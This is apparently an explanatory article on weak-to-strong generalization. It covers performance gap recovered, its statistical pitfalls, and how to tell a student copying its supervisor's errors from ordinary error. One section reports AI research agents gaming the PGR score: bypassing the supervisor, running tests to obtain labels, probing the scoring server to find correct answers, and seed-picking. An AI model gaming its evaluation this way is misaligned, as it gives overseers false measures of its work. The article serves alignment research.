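# Signs that weak-to-strong generalization is failing, and which of them can be measured without ground truth

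## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and what would count as failure?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns from the answers of a less capable supervisor and ends up performing better than that supervisor. A team at OpenAI introduced the term in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which offered it as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The supervisor is sometimes wrong, and the hope is that the stronger model, called the student, learns the intended task without learning the supervisor's mistakes. If it does learn them, the failure may be hard to notice, because the people best placed to notice it are the ones who gave the wrong answers.

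### Why human feedback runs short

Developers shape today's AI assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which response people prefer. They then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one.

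Suppose an assistant delivers a program of a million intricate lines. According to Burns and colleagues, a reviewer would have to judge whether the code does what the user intended, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, and whether it is safe to run. Nobody can read a million lines that carefully, so a reviewer might run the program on a few inputs, see nothing wrong and approve it. Training would then reward code that looks right on a partial check. Smaller versions of this problem already occur. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point to earlier work in which human labels led language models to imitate human mistakes, or to write false claims that people rated highly. According to Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, OpenAI's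 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in 2026 that no lab had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

Flawed labels may still be good enough. A model that can write complicated code has presumably also learned, from pretraining on large amounts of text, a good deal about whether code follows an instruction. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which of the student's existing abilities to apply, rather than teach a new one, and rough labels may be enough for that.

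### The experiment

Burns and colleagues tested this with a small model in place of the human. The procedure for any task with known answers is as follows.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, meaning the correct answers. (To fine-tune a model is to continue its training on a narrower set of examples.) This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor answer a fresh set of questions. Its answers, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. They can be plain classes such as "yes" and "no", or probabilities, which are known as soft labels.
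3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. This is the ceiling model, and its score stands for what the large model can do under perfect supervision.
5. Score all three on test questions that none of them has seen, again using ground truth.

The team ran this experiment with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to binary classification, a set of chess puzzles, and predicting human preferences, as ChatGPT's reward model does.

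The ceiling model is there for fairness. Some questions are beyond the large model however well anyone trains it, and a student that misses those has not been let down by its labels. What matters is the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling, and how much of it the student covers. The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

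If a supervisor answers 70% of the test questions correctly, a student 78.5% and a ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 8.5 points out of a possible 20, so its PGR is 8.5 / 20 = 0.425. A student that matches the ceiling gets 1, one that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative number. Because PGR is a share of the possible gain, the same 8.5 points would give 0.85 if the ceiling were 80%. In the OpenAI experiments, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on language tasks, while students usually recovered about a tenth on reward modeling.

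Researchers still use PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude, look for better ways to train a student on weak labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days. They did not have the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and get a PGR back, so their search relied on ground truth throughout.

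The same project also showed a limit of PGR, which measures how accurate the student became but not whether it learned from its supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on the math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. The agent dropped the supervisor and had the strong model pick that answer every time. Anthropic disqualified the entry.

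### The task, or the supervisor's way of answering

Training on weak labels rewards the student for matching them, which it can do most directly by predicting what the supervisor would say, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student fitting the labels imperfectly. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, explains this in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student's prior favors the truth and can outweigh that evidence when data is limited.

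The worry about imitation is older than these experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. The developers add another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and train it on simple cases in which people can see what happened.

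A reporter could do well on those cases in two ways. It could translate the predictor's information about the vault into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call direct translation. Or it could work out what a person would conclude from the video and give that as its answer. They call this second kind of reporter a human simulator. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The predictor gets the video right only because its calculations somehow include the swap. A direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, but a human simulator would report that it is still there, because a person watching the video would believe that.

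If the people who label the training cases never make mistakes, both reporters give the same answers on those cases, so training doesn't favor either. If they do make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces them, and penalizes the direct translator for being right. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling errors aside because they think the problem is serious enough without them. In weak-to-strong training, however, the labels contain errors from the start. For example, a supervisor with 70% accuracy mislabels three questions in ten.

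On 1,000 yes-or-no test questions, the supervisor from the worked case gets 700 right and 300 wrong. A student that has learned only to predict the supervisor matches all 1,000 of its answers and scores 70%. A student that has learned the task perfectly agrees with the supervisor on the 700 and disagrees on the 300. Real students don't fit either description exactly, and even the ceiling model misses 100 questions, probably including some of the 700. Still, a correct answer on any of the 700 is equally consistent with predicting the supervisor and with learning the task, so only the 300 can distinguish the two. Identifying those 300 requires ground truth, and a developer who has only weak labels can't tell which of the 1,000 are wrong.

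Better feedback would shrink the 300, but it might not remove the ambiguity. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, one that reports what it believes. This holds even if all the feedback is correct, because training may instead produce an agent that simulates the evaluation. Their running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about rainfall against the reports, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so the training score cannot depend directly on whether the sun was out, even if the model could guess well.

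The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. The experiments are more encouraging. In the OpenAI tests, students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, which a pure simulator cannot do. But the margins varied widely, and a student can simulate its supervisor on some questions and not on others.

### Degrees of failure

The mildest failure is a student that improves little on its weak supervisor. Under OpenAI's usage, any PGR above 0 counts as weak-to-strong generalization, even if the student recovers only a twentieth of the gap. A developer who wanted the large model's full ability would still consider that a failure. How high the PGR must be depends on the use, and one that is good enough for a movie-review classifier could be too low for a model that checks code for security flaws.

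Copied mistakes are a separate problem because they can occur even when PGR is fairly high. For example, the human reviewers of a large program might make random slips when they are tired, and also always approve one type of security hole that none of them knows about. A student trained on their verdicts could correct the slips, which have no pattern to learn, but still approve the hole every time. It would then be more accurate than the reviewers overall. This is arguably worse than a small gain spread evenly over all questions, since the reviewers who might catch the student's remaining errors would miss the security hole too.

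A student can also do worse than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and then had them label images from ImageNet-C, which contains the same kind of pictures with 19 types of corruption. On 11 of the 19 types, the student did worse than its supervisor. They compare this to a radiologist who knows one type of scan and misreads those from another machine. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have the same accuracy, so one that does worse, and therefore has a negative PGR, must be adding errors of its own, whether or not it also copies its supervisor's.

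### What makes a sign of failure useful

An observation is a useful sign if it appears when the method fails, is absent when the method works, and can be computed with what a developer has. Each condition rules out some plausible signs. Checking a student's answers for contradictions may not reveal that it is simulating a careful and consistent supervisor. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, a perfect student would match 95% of the weak labels, so that level of agreement doesn't show that a student is imitating the supervisor.

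PGR does well on the first two counts, at least for failures that show up in overall accuracy, but it fails the third because every accuracy in the formula requires ground truth, as does training the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they use correct answers for scientific purposes and that nobody will have them for tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model happens to generalize as intended, someone has to verify it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

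Without ground truth, a developer still has the inputs, the weak labels, the student's answers and stated probabilities, the student's internal activations, and the original model from before fine-tuning. A sign computed from inputs and model outputs alone is label-free. With effort, the developer may also obtain some audited labels, a small set of answers checked carefully enough to serve as ground truth. Burns and colleagues suggest several properties of a well-generalizing student that might be measurable without ground truth: it disagrees with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, its answers are consistent with one another, and the concept it has learned comes naturally to the model. The first property is difficult to measure because a developer can count disagreements but needs the correct answers to know whether they occur where the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues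 leave open whether a student's error can be reliably estimated without labels.

There are three main candidates for signs that weak-to-strong generalization is failing. The student may recover a shrinking share of the performance gap. It may copy the supervisor's systematic errors, which it can learn to predict because they follow a pattern in the input. Its confidence may also match the supervisor's, whether or not the answer is right.

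## What does a shrinking share of the recovered gap show?

People will probably not get much better at judging answers as AI models grow. Experimenters can imitate this by keeping one supervisor and training larger and larger students on its labels. If PGR falls along the way, each larger student uses a smaller share of its extra ability. Extrapolated to models far more capable than people, that trend suggests human labels would bring out very little of what those models can do. Burns and colleagues saw such a fall on one of their three types of task. But PGR is a ratio of two differences, so it can fall while the student is improving, and small measurement errors can change it a lot.

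### How PGR changed with model size

On the 22 language datasets, Burns and colleagues found that the median PGR rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor. Even the weakest supervisors gave a PGR above 0.2 when the student had many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. On reward modeling, PGR stayed near 0.1 for most supervisor-student pairs and almost never passed 0.2, even when the two were close in compute.

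On chess puzzles, where the models had to name the best first move, PGR fell as the student grew for any given supervisor. It could exceed 0.4 when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. The students' accuracy leveled off as they grew. Since the supervisor's accuracy was fixed, PGR could keep falling only if the ceiling was rising. Larger models could learn to solve more puzzles when trained on correct answers, but their extra size helped little when they were trained on weak labels.

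Burns and colleagues partly fixed this with a method called bootstrapping. The supervisor labeled puzzles for a slightly larger model, that model labeled puzzles for a second, larger one, and the second model labeled puzzles for the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling, where PGR had not been falling.

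PGR can also shrink during a single training run. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward modeling task often rose at first and then dropped well before it had seen all the training data once. The same happened on language tasks, where stopping each student when it was most accurate would have given a PGR 0.15 higher than at the end of training. Choosing when to stop by the student's agreement with held-out weak labels, which needs no ground truth, gave only about a third of that improvement. A fall within one run is easier to interpret than a fall across model sizes, because the supervisor and the ceiling stay the same and only the student changes.

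More recent measurements on open models look more like the language results than the chess results. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise newer models on text classification. Average PGR was 0.11 for a Qwen2.5 student with half a billion parameters and 0.30 for one with 7 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it was 0.03 at 1 billion parameters and 0.17 at 8 billion. PGR rose with student size in both families, though two sizes per family are weak evidence of a trend.

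Two other papers bear on the question, though neither reports PGR. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion parameters. Wide gaps may be harder to cross, but the larger supervisor presumably also gave better labels, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), students learned during pretraining partly from another model's next-word predictions. Every smaller supervisor made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text of the kind it had trained on. Weak supervision still helped with unfamiliar text and later tasks, so whether the student gained or lost depended on the measure.

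### When PGR falls and the student improves

Suppose a supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly. One student trained on its labels reaches 70% and its ceiling model reaches 80%, so the student's PGR is 10 / 20 = 0.50. A larger student trained on the same labels reaches 75%, but its ceiling is 95%, so its PGR is 15 / 35, or about 0.43. The larger student has a lower PGR even though it answers more questions correctly, and a developer who only wanted accurate answers would choose it.

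The lower PGR is still a warning sign because the amount of unused ability has doubled. The smaller student falls 10 points short of what its model could do with correct labels, and the larger student falls 20 points short. This matters if the unused ability includes, for example, recognizing a security flaw that the supervisor overlooks.

If the larger student had instead reached only 65% under the same 95% ceiling, its PGR would be 5 / 35, or 0.14, and this time the student would have become worse. Because PGR falls in both cases, a published PGR trend is hard to interpret without the three accuracies behind it, which show whether the student itself got worse.

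A steady PGR can be just as misleading. Jeon and colleagues trained two medical models, Meditron 7B and Meditron 70B, on labels from the same small supervisor, which scored 25.7% on medical exam questions. PGR was about 0.18 for both, but the 7B model gained 0.3 points and the 70B model gained 1.9, because the 70B model had a much higher ceiling.

Changing the supervisor causes a similar problem. If a supervisor scores 60%, its student 75% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 0.75. If a better supervisor scores 70% and the student still scores 75%, PGR falls to 0.50. The relevant trend is therefore measured with the supervisor fixed.

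Even a good PGR doesn't establish that the weak labels were worth using. The experimenter has some correct labels, since the supervisor learned from them, and could train the strong model on those directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second measure, the outperforming ratio, which is the error of that directly trained model divided by the student's error. If the ratio is below 1, direct training gives the better model and takes less work. In the earlier example, a student at 78.5% had a PGR of 0.425. If the same strong model could reach 80% from the few correct labels alone, training the student on weak labels would have been wasted effort, but its PGR would still be 0.425.

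### Why small gaps make PGR unreliable

Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model score 70%, 72% and 74%. PGR is 2 / 4 = 0.5, which looks like a moderate success. But a test set of about 2,000 questions leaves a standard error of roughly one point on each of these accuracies. If the three errors are independent, a standard approximation for the error of a ratio gives:

SE(PGR) ≈ (s / D) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

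Here s is the standard error of each accuracy and D is the gap between supervisor and ceiling. With s = 1 and D = 4, the standard error of the recovered share is √1.5 / 4, or about 0.31. A 95% interval would then run from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the student could be slightly worse than its supervisor or could match the ceiling. If the gap were 20 points, the same errors in accuracy would give a standard error of only 0.06.

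The fall from 0.50 to 0.43 in the earlier example could also be due to chance. If each score has a standard error of one point and both PGRs share a supervisor, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.065, nearly as large as the fall. Scoring all the models on the same questions helps, because an unusually hard set lowers every score. But it doesn't remove the variation between training runs, which shows up only when training is repeated.

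Some published results have gaps too small to use. EleutherAI had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets and found a positive PGR on 21 of them. On the other four, all three models scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so there was practically nothing to recover, and EleutherAI left those datasets out. One method that Jeon and colleagues tested on product reviews produced a PGR of −2.63. The student scored 63.2%, 4.5 points below the supervisor's 67.7%, but the ceiling was only 1.7 points above the supervisor. An average that includes such a value mostly reflects that one narrow gap.

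### Students that fall below their supervisors

A negative PGR is easier to interpret than a small positive one. It means the student did worse than its supervisor, as long as the ceiling is above the supervisor. Jeon and colleagues got negative values under distribution shift, by giving supervisors data unlike their training data.

In their experiment with corrupted photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a newer network, DINO ResNet50. PGR was 0.74 on ordinary photographs, 0.44 on oversaturated ones, 0.10 on heavily compressed ones, and −0.09 on ones blurred as if by frosted glass. The count of 11 failures among the 19 types of corruption comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. PGR was negative for 6 types with the original AlexNet and for 14 when the researchers retrained its final layer.

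Most of the losses were small, and none reached two points of accuracy. The students' tiny gains are more striking. On images with altered contrast, in the second version, the supervisor scored 8.4%, the student 8.5% and the ceiling model 52.4%. The PGR was positive even though the student recovered only about 0.1 points of a 44-point gap.

Jeon and colleagues also tried three datasets where the shift occurs naturally: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue scans from a new hospital, and satellite images from a later period. They used AlexNet again as the supervisor, with a larger DINO model as the student, and averaged the results over ten runs.

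| Data | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| Wildlife, new locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 0.04 |
| Tissue scans, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 0.02 |
| Satellite images, later period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −0.01 |

The half-point loss on satellite images is weak evidence that the student was really worse than its supervisor, since the supervisor's accuracy alone had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs. The evidence that weak labels recovered very little of the gap is much stronger, because the gaps were 30 to 50 points wide.

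Copying the supervisor is only one possible cause. A supervisor that is right a quarter of the time gives its student little to learn from, even if its errors follow no pattern. The ceiling model may also have learned new facts about the hospital or the cameras from its correct labels, in which case part of the gap reflects knowledge the student didn't already have. PGR can't distinguish between these causes. On product reviews, the same kind of shift lowered PGR but didn't make it negative. It fell from 0.53 to 0.30 for a Qwen student and from 0.31 to 0.11 for a Llama student.

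Jeon and colleagues reduced the problem by training the student on several supervisors at once and letting it learn how much weight to give each. With three supervisors, this raised the average PGR on the three natural shifts from 0.02 to 0.16, which still left most of the gap unrecovered.

### What happened when AI agents searched for a high PGR

Anthropic's automated researcher project, published in April 2026, produced the highest PGR in any of these experiments, and it also shows how much such a result depends on how people or agents search for it. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The three tasks were to judge which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a math problem was right, and whether a program was right. Each task had one test set similar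 to the training data and another that was harder or came from a different source, such as a national math competition.

The human baseline of 0.23 on chat preferences came from tuning four earlier methods. One trained the student on all the weak labels, another trained it on only the confident ones, a third drew out the student's own judgments without labels, and the fourth taught it to write critiques that would help the supervisor. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, shared their findings and code and reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and progressed much less, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

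Several of the methods corrected the weak labels before the student learned from them. One, with a PGR of 0.78, started with which of two replies the strong model preferred before any fine-tuning. It then used clues such as the supervisor's confidence to estimate how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each type of example. It combined the strong model's preference with this estimate to produce the corrected labels.

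To test whether the results depended on the chat data, the researchers applied the two best methods to the other tasks, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute the poor code result to the second method's heavy reliance on the student's answers before fine-tuning, which were much worse on code than on math.

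A trial on a larger model was less successful. The researchers applied the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of chat preferences. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The trial covered only one method and one model, so The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* slightly overstates the outcome when it describes the earlier results as having vanished in production. The method behind the 0.97 may not have been tried at this scale. Anthropic's announcement calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that Sonnet 4's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and they tried only one simple way of eliciting them. The 0.5-point gain is also not a PGR, and it could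 be a sizable share of the gap or almost none of it, depending on the gap's size.

#### How the agents gamed the score

Besides choosing the most common answer to each math problem, the agents found other ways to raise PGR without improving weak-to-strong training. On the coding task, they wrote tests and ran the programs, which gave them the correct labels directly. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, and used the fact that some models' programs were right more often than others'.

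Agents also used the scoring server to find correct answers. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one, submitted again and compared the scores. If the score went up, the new answer was correct. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 20-point gap, correcting one answer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005. Agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a student that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this.

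The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The researchers had chosen second test sets that differed from the training data, but these did not expose the problem on math and code, because methods that exploited patterns in the data scored well on them too. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

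#### Choosing the best of many scores

Repeated scoring inflates the result even without any trickery. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so, as Wen and colleagues write, "essentially our test set is a validation set", which is data for choosing between methods, not for judging the final choice. Every score is partly luck, and the highest-scoring method probably had more luck than most. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent and normally distributed, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.05, that would add 0.13 to PGR.

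A bias of that size is much too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the 0.94 on math makes luck even less likely. The improvement on these two small models is probably real, though 0.97 is probably too high.

A later project took more precautions. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Their measure of progress, which closely resembles PGR, was the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. They acknowledge that their best result, chosen from about 150 scored methods, is biased upward. The agents handed in trained models and never saw the test questions. The researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents, and then tested the chosen methods on simulated conversations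 that had played no part in the choice. The top method still beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviors.

These precautions deal with luck and gaming, but they still require a trustworthy score. Burns and colleagues also relied on one, on a smaller scale. They compared their students with ground truth many times while developing their methods, and held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. So when a method has a high PGR, someone has usually used correct answers to choose it, even if the student trained only on weak labels.

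### Why PGR cannot be computed for a superhuman task

Computing PGR requires ground truth to score the three models and to train the ceiling model. Training the ceiling model takes a whole set of correct answers for the task, and a developer who had those would have no reason to use weak labels.

A developer could use a modest number of audited labels on the test set to estimate how far the student is ahead of its supervisor, but not to find the ceiling. The developer could only assume that the ceiling is no higher than 100%. With a supervisor at 70% and a student at 78.5%, PGR would then be at least 8.5 / 30, or 0.28. This lower limit doesn't show whether PGR is falling. As students grow, their true ceilings may rise from 80% to 95% while the assumed ceiling stays at 100%, so the calculation would miss the change that makes PGR fall.

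Another option is to replace the correct answers with a judge. In some of their experiments, Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4o compare responses, and calculated PGR from each model's win rate. That works if the judge is reliable on the task. But a developer couldn't check the judge on a task humans can't evaluate, and a judge with the same blind spots as the supervisor would score a student higher for copying the supervisor's errors.

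Finally, a developer could measure PGR on easier tasks with known answers and assume that the result carries over to the hard task. That assumption can fail. The agents' second-best method recovered three quarters of the gap on math but made the student worse on code. The researchers could see the difference only because they had correct answers for both.

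## How can copying the supervisor's mistakes be told from ordinary error?

PGR depends on how many questions a student gets right, not on which ones. A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes can therefore have the same PGR as one that makes its own. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to compare, question by question, the student's answers with the supervisor's.

The simplest comparison is agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. High agreement can mean that the student matches the supervisor's right answers, its wrong answers, or both. An experimenter with ground truth can distinguish these cases by measuring agreement separately on the questions the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. Agreement on the supervisor's wrong answers is called the copied-error rate, though it also counts mistakes the student would have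 made anyway.

### Two students with the same accuracy

The supervisor in the earlier example answers 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Student A gives the same answer as the supervisor on 95% of those 700 questions and on 60% of the 300 the supervisor gets wrong. Student B does so on 85% and 36.7%. With only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so both students answer 785 questions correctly.

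| Out of 1,000 questions | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a correct answer | 665 | 595 |
| Corrects a mistake | 120 | 190 |
| Copies a mistake | 180 | 110 |
| Makes a new mistake | 35 | 105 |
| Total correct | 785 | 785 |
| Total agreement | 845 | 705 |

Both students score 78.5%, and with a ceiling of 90% both have a PGR of 0.425. Both make 215 mistakes, but A shares 180 of its mistakes with the supervisor, while B shares 110. A supervisor checking A's work would see nothing wrong with those 180, and an audit of every disagreement between A and the supervisor would miss them too.

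In general, let p be the supervisor's accuracy, a the share of its correct answers that the student matches, and c the copied-error rate. On a two-class task:

student accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × c

The formula for agreement holds for any number of possible answers, but the formula for accuracy holds only when there are exactly two. With more than two, a student can reject the supervisor's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one.

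Subtracting one formula from the other gives a quick check for two-class tasks:

agreement − student accuracy = (1 − p) × (2c − 1)

A student's agreement with its supervisor is higher than its accuracy exactly when it copies more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Student A's agreement is 6 points above its accuracy, and student B's is 8 points below.

### A lower limit on copying

Measuring the copied-error rate directly requires knowing which of the supervisor's answers are wrong. An experimenter who knows only the supervisor's overall accuracy can still find a lower limit. The student can't match more correct answers than the supervisor gave, so any agreement beyond the supervisor's accuracy must come from copied mistakes:

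c ≥ (agreement − p) / (1 − p)

For student A, this gives 14.5 / 30, so A copies at least 48% of the mistakes. For B, it gives 0.5 / 30, which is under 2%. The true rates are 60% and 36.7%, so the limit is fairly close for A and almost useless for B. B gets many of the 700 wrong, and each new mistake lowers agreement by as much as a copied one raises it. A low limit is therefore no evidence that a student isn't copying. The limit also depends on a good estimate of the supervisor's accuracy. An estimate of 75% instead of 70% would lower the limit for A from 48% to 38%.

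Agreement also doesn't show whether the student was right to disagree. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases with the same inputs, weak labels and student, and therefore the same agreement. Only the correct answers differ. In both cases, the student leaves out one component of the supervisor's answers. This lowers the squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 where the component was a mistake, but raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 where the component was correct.

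### Mistakes that models share without copying

Some questions mislead almost any model, so a student can repeat its supervisor's mistake without having learned it from the weak labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

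Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. But accurate models made similar mistakes even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these connections. Many of the models probably learned from much the same text, and some may have trained on other models' output, so their mistakes aren't fully independent. Still, an experimenter should expect this kind of overlap before any weak-to-strong training.

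Models can also make the same mistake because a question's wrong options were badly chosen. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was especially attractive. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Shared mistakes also distort models' judgments when they grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

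A copied-error rate is hard to interpret without a comparison model that never saw the weak labels. The natural choice is the ceiling model, which is the strong model trained on ground-truth labels. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes, including 70 of the supervisor's 300. That 23% overlap with the supervisor's mistakes can't come from the weak labels, so it must have other causes, such as hard questions, similar pretraining, or errors in the answer key. If nobody has trained a ceiling model, the strong model from before fine-tuning can be used instead, although some of its mistakes may come from misunderstanding the task.

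### Correcting for chance

Even this comparison slightly overstates how much the student copies, because the student makes more mistakes than the ceiling model and so will share more of the supervisor's mistakes by chance. If both models' mistakes were independent of the supervisor's, a student with 78.5% accuracy would still repeat 21.5% of the supervisor's mistakes, while a ceiling model with 90% accuracy would repeat 10%.

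Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this. Error consistency, which comes from research comparing image classifiers with people, is:

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if their mistakes were independent. For models with accuracies p and q, the expected share is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q). A similarity of 0 means the overlap is no greater than chance, and 1 means the two models are wrong on exactly the same questions.

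For either student and the supervisor, the expected share is 0.614. A's observed share is 0.845, which gives a similarity of 0.60, and B's is 0.705, which gives 0.24. The ceiling model in the example has an observed share of 0.74 and an expected share of 0.66, which also gives 0.24. So B's mistakes are no more like the supervisor's than the ceiling model's are, although B's copied-error rate of 36.7% looked high beside 23%. A's mistakes are much more like the supervisor's, and hard questions alone don't explain that.

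Error consistency has two weaknesses outside simple cases. It treats two different wrong answers as a match, and it ignores probabilities, so a model that puts 51% on "yes" counts as the opposite of one that puts 49% on it. Goel and colleagues correct both with a measure they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions replaces the observed share. The expected share becomes:

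m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option. The final factor is the chance that two models choosing wrong options at random choose the same one. On a two-class task with plain yes-or-no answers, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency. The observed part is label-free, but the expected part isn't, because it depends on how often each model is right.

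#### Similar mistakes and smaller gains

Goel and colleagues then tested whether this similarity predicts how much a strong model gains from weak labels. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong models of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI experiments. Before training, they measured how similar the supervisor's mistakes were to the strong model's. The more similar the mistakes, the less the strong model improved, with a correlation of −0.85.

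Much of this relationship comes from differences in accuracy between the two models. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained only about an eighth of the remaining variation. Similarity may still help a developer choose between supervisors, but it is measured before training, so it isn't evidence that a student has copied anything.

In the same experiments, Goel and colleagues tested for copying more directly by dividing the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model got them right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, students were right 71.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so the students must have repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%, even though the same strong model answered those questions correctly when trained on ground truth. This figure probably overstates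 copying a little, because separate training runs of one model don't make exactly the same mistakes.

Following the supervisor can also help. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor had and the strong model lacked. Some of this accuracy could again come from variation between runs. But if their explanation is even partly right, the ceiling model isn't a true upper limit, and a method that discouraged all agreement with the supervisor would lose some correct answers.

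The overlap to expect without copying may also be increasing. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 public models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. If the trend continues, a given overlap between a supervisor and a student will be weaker evidence of copying. However, they compared models of similar ability, and the trend may not hold for a weak supervisor and a much stronger student.

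### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that students given ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels had high agreement with their supervisors on all three types of task and at all model sizes. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. By the lower limit above, the students in those cases must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

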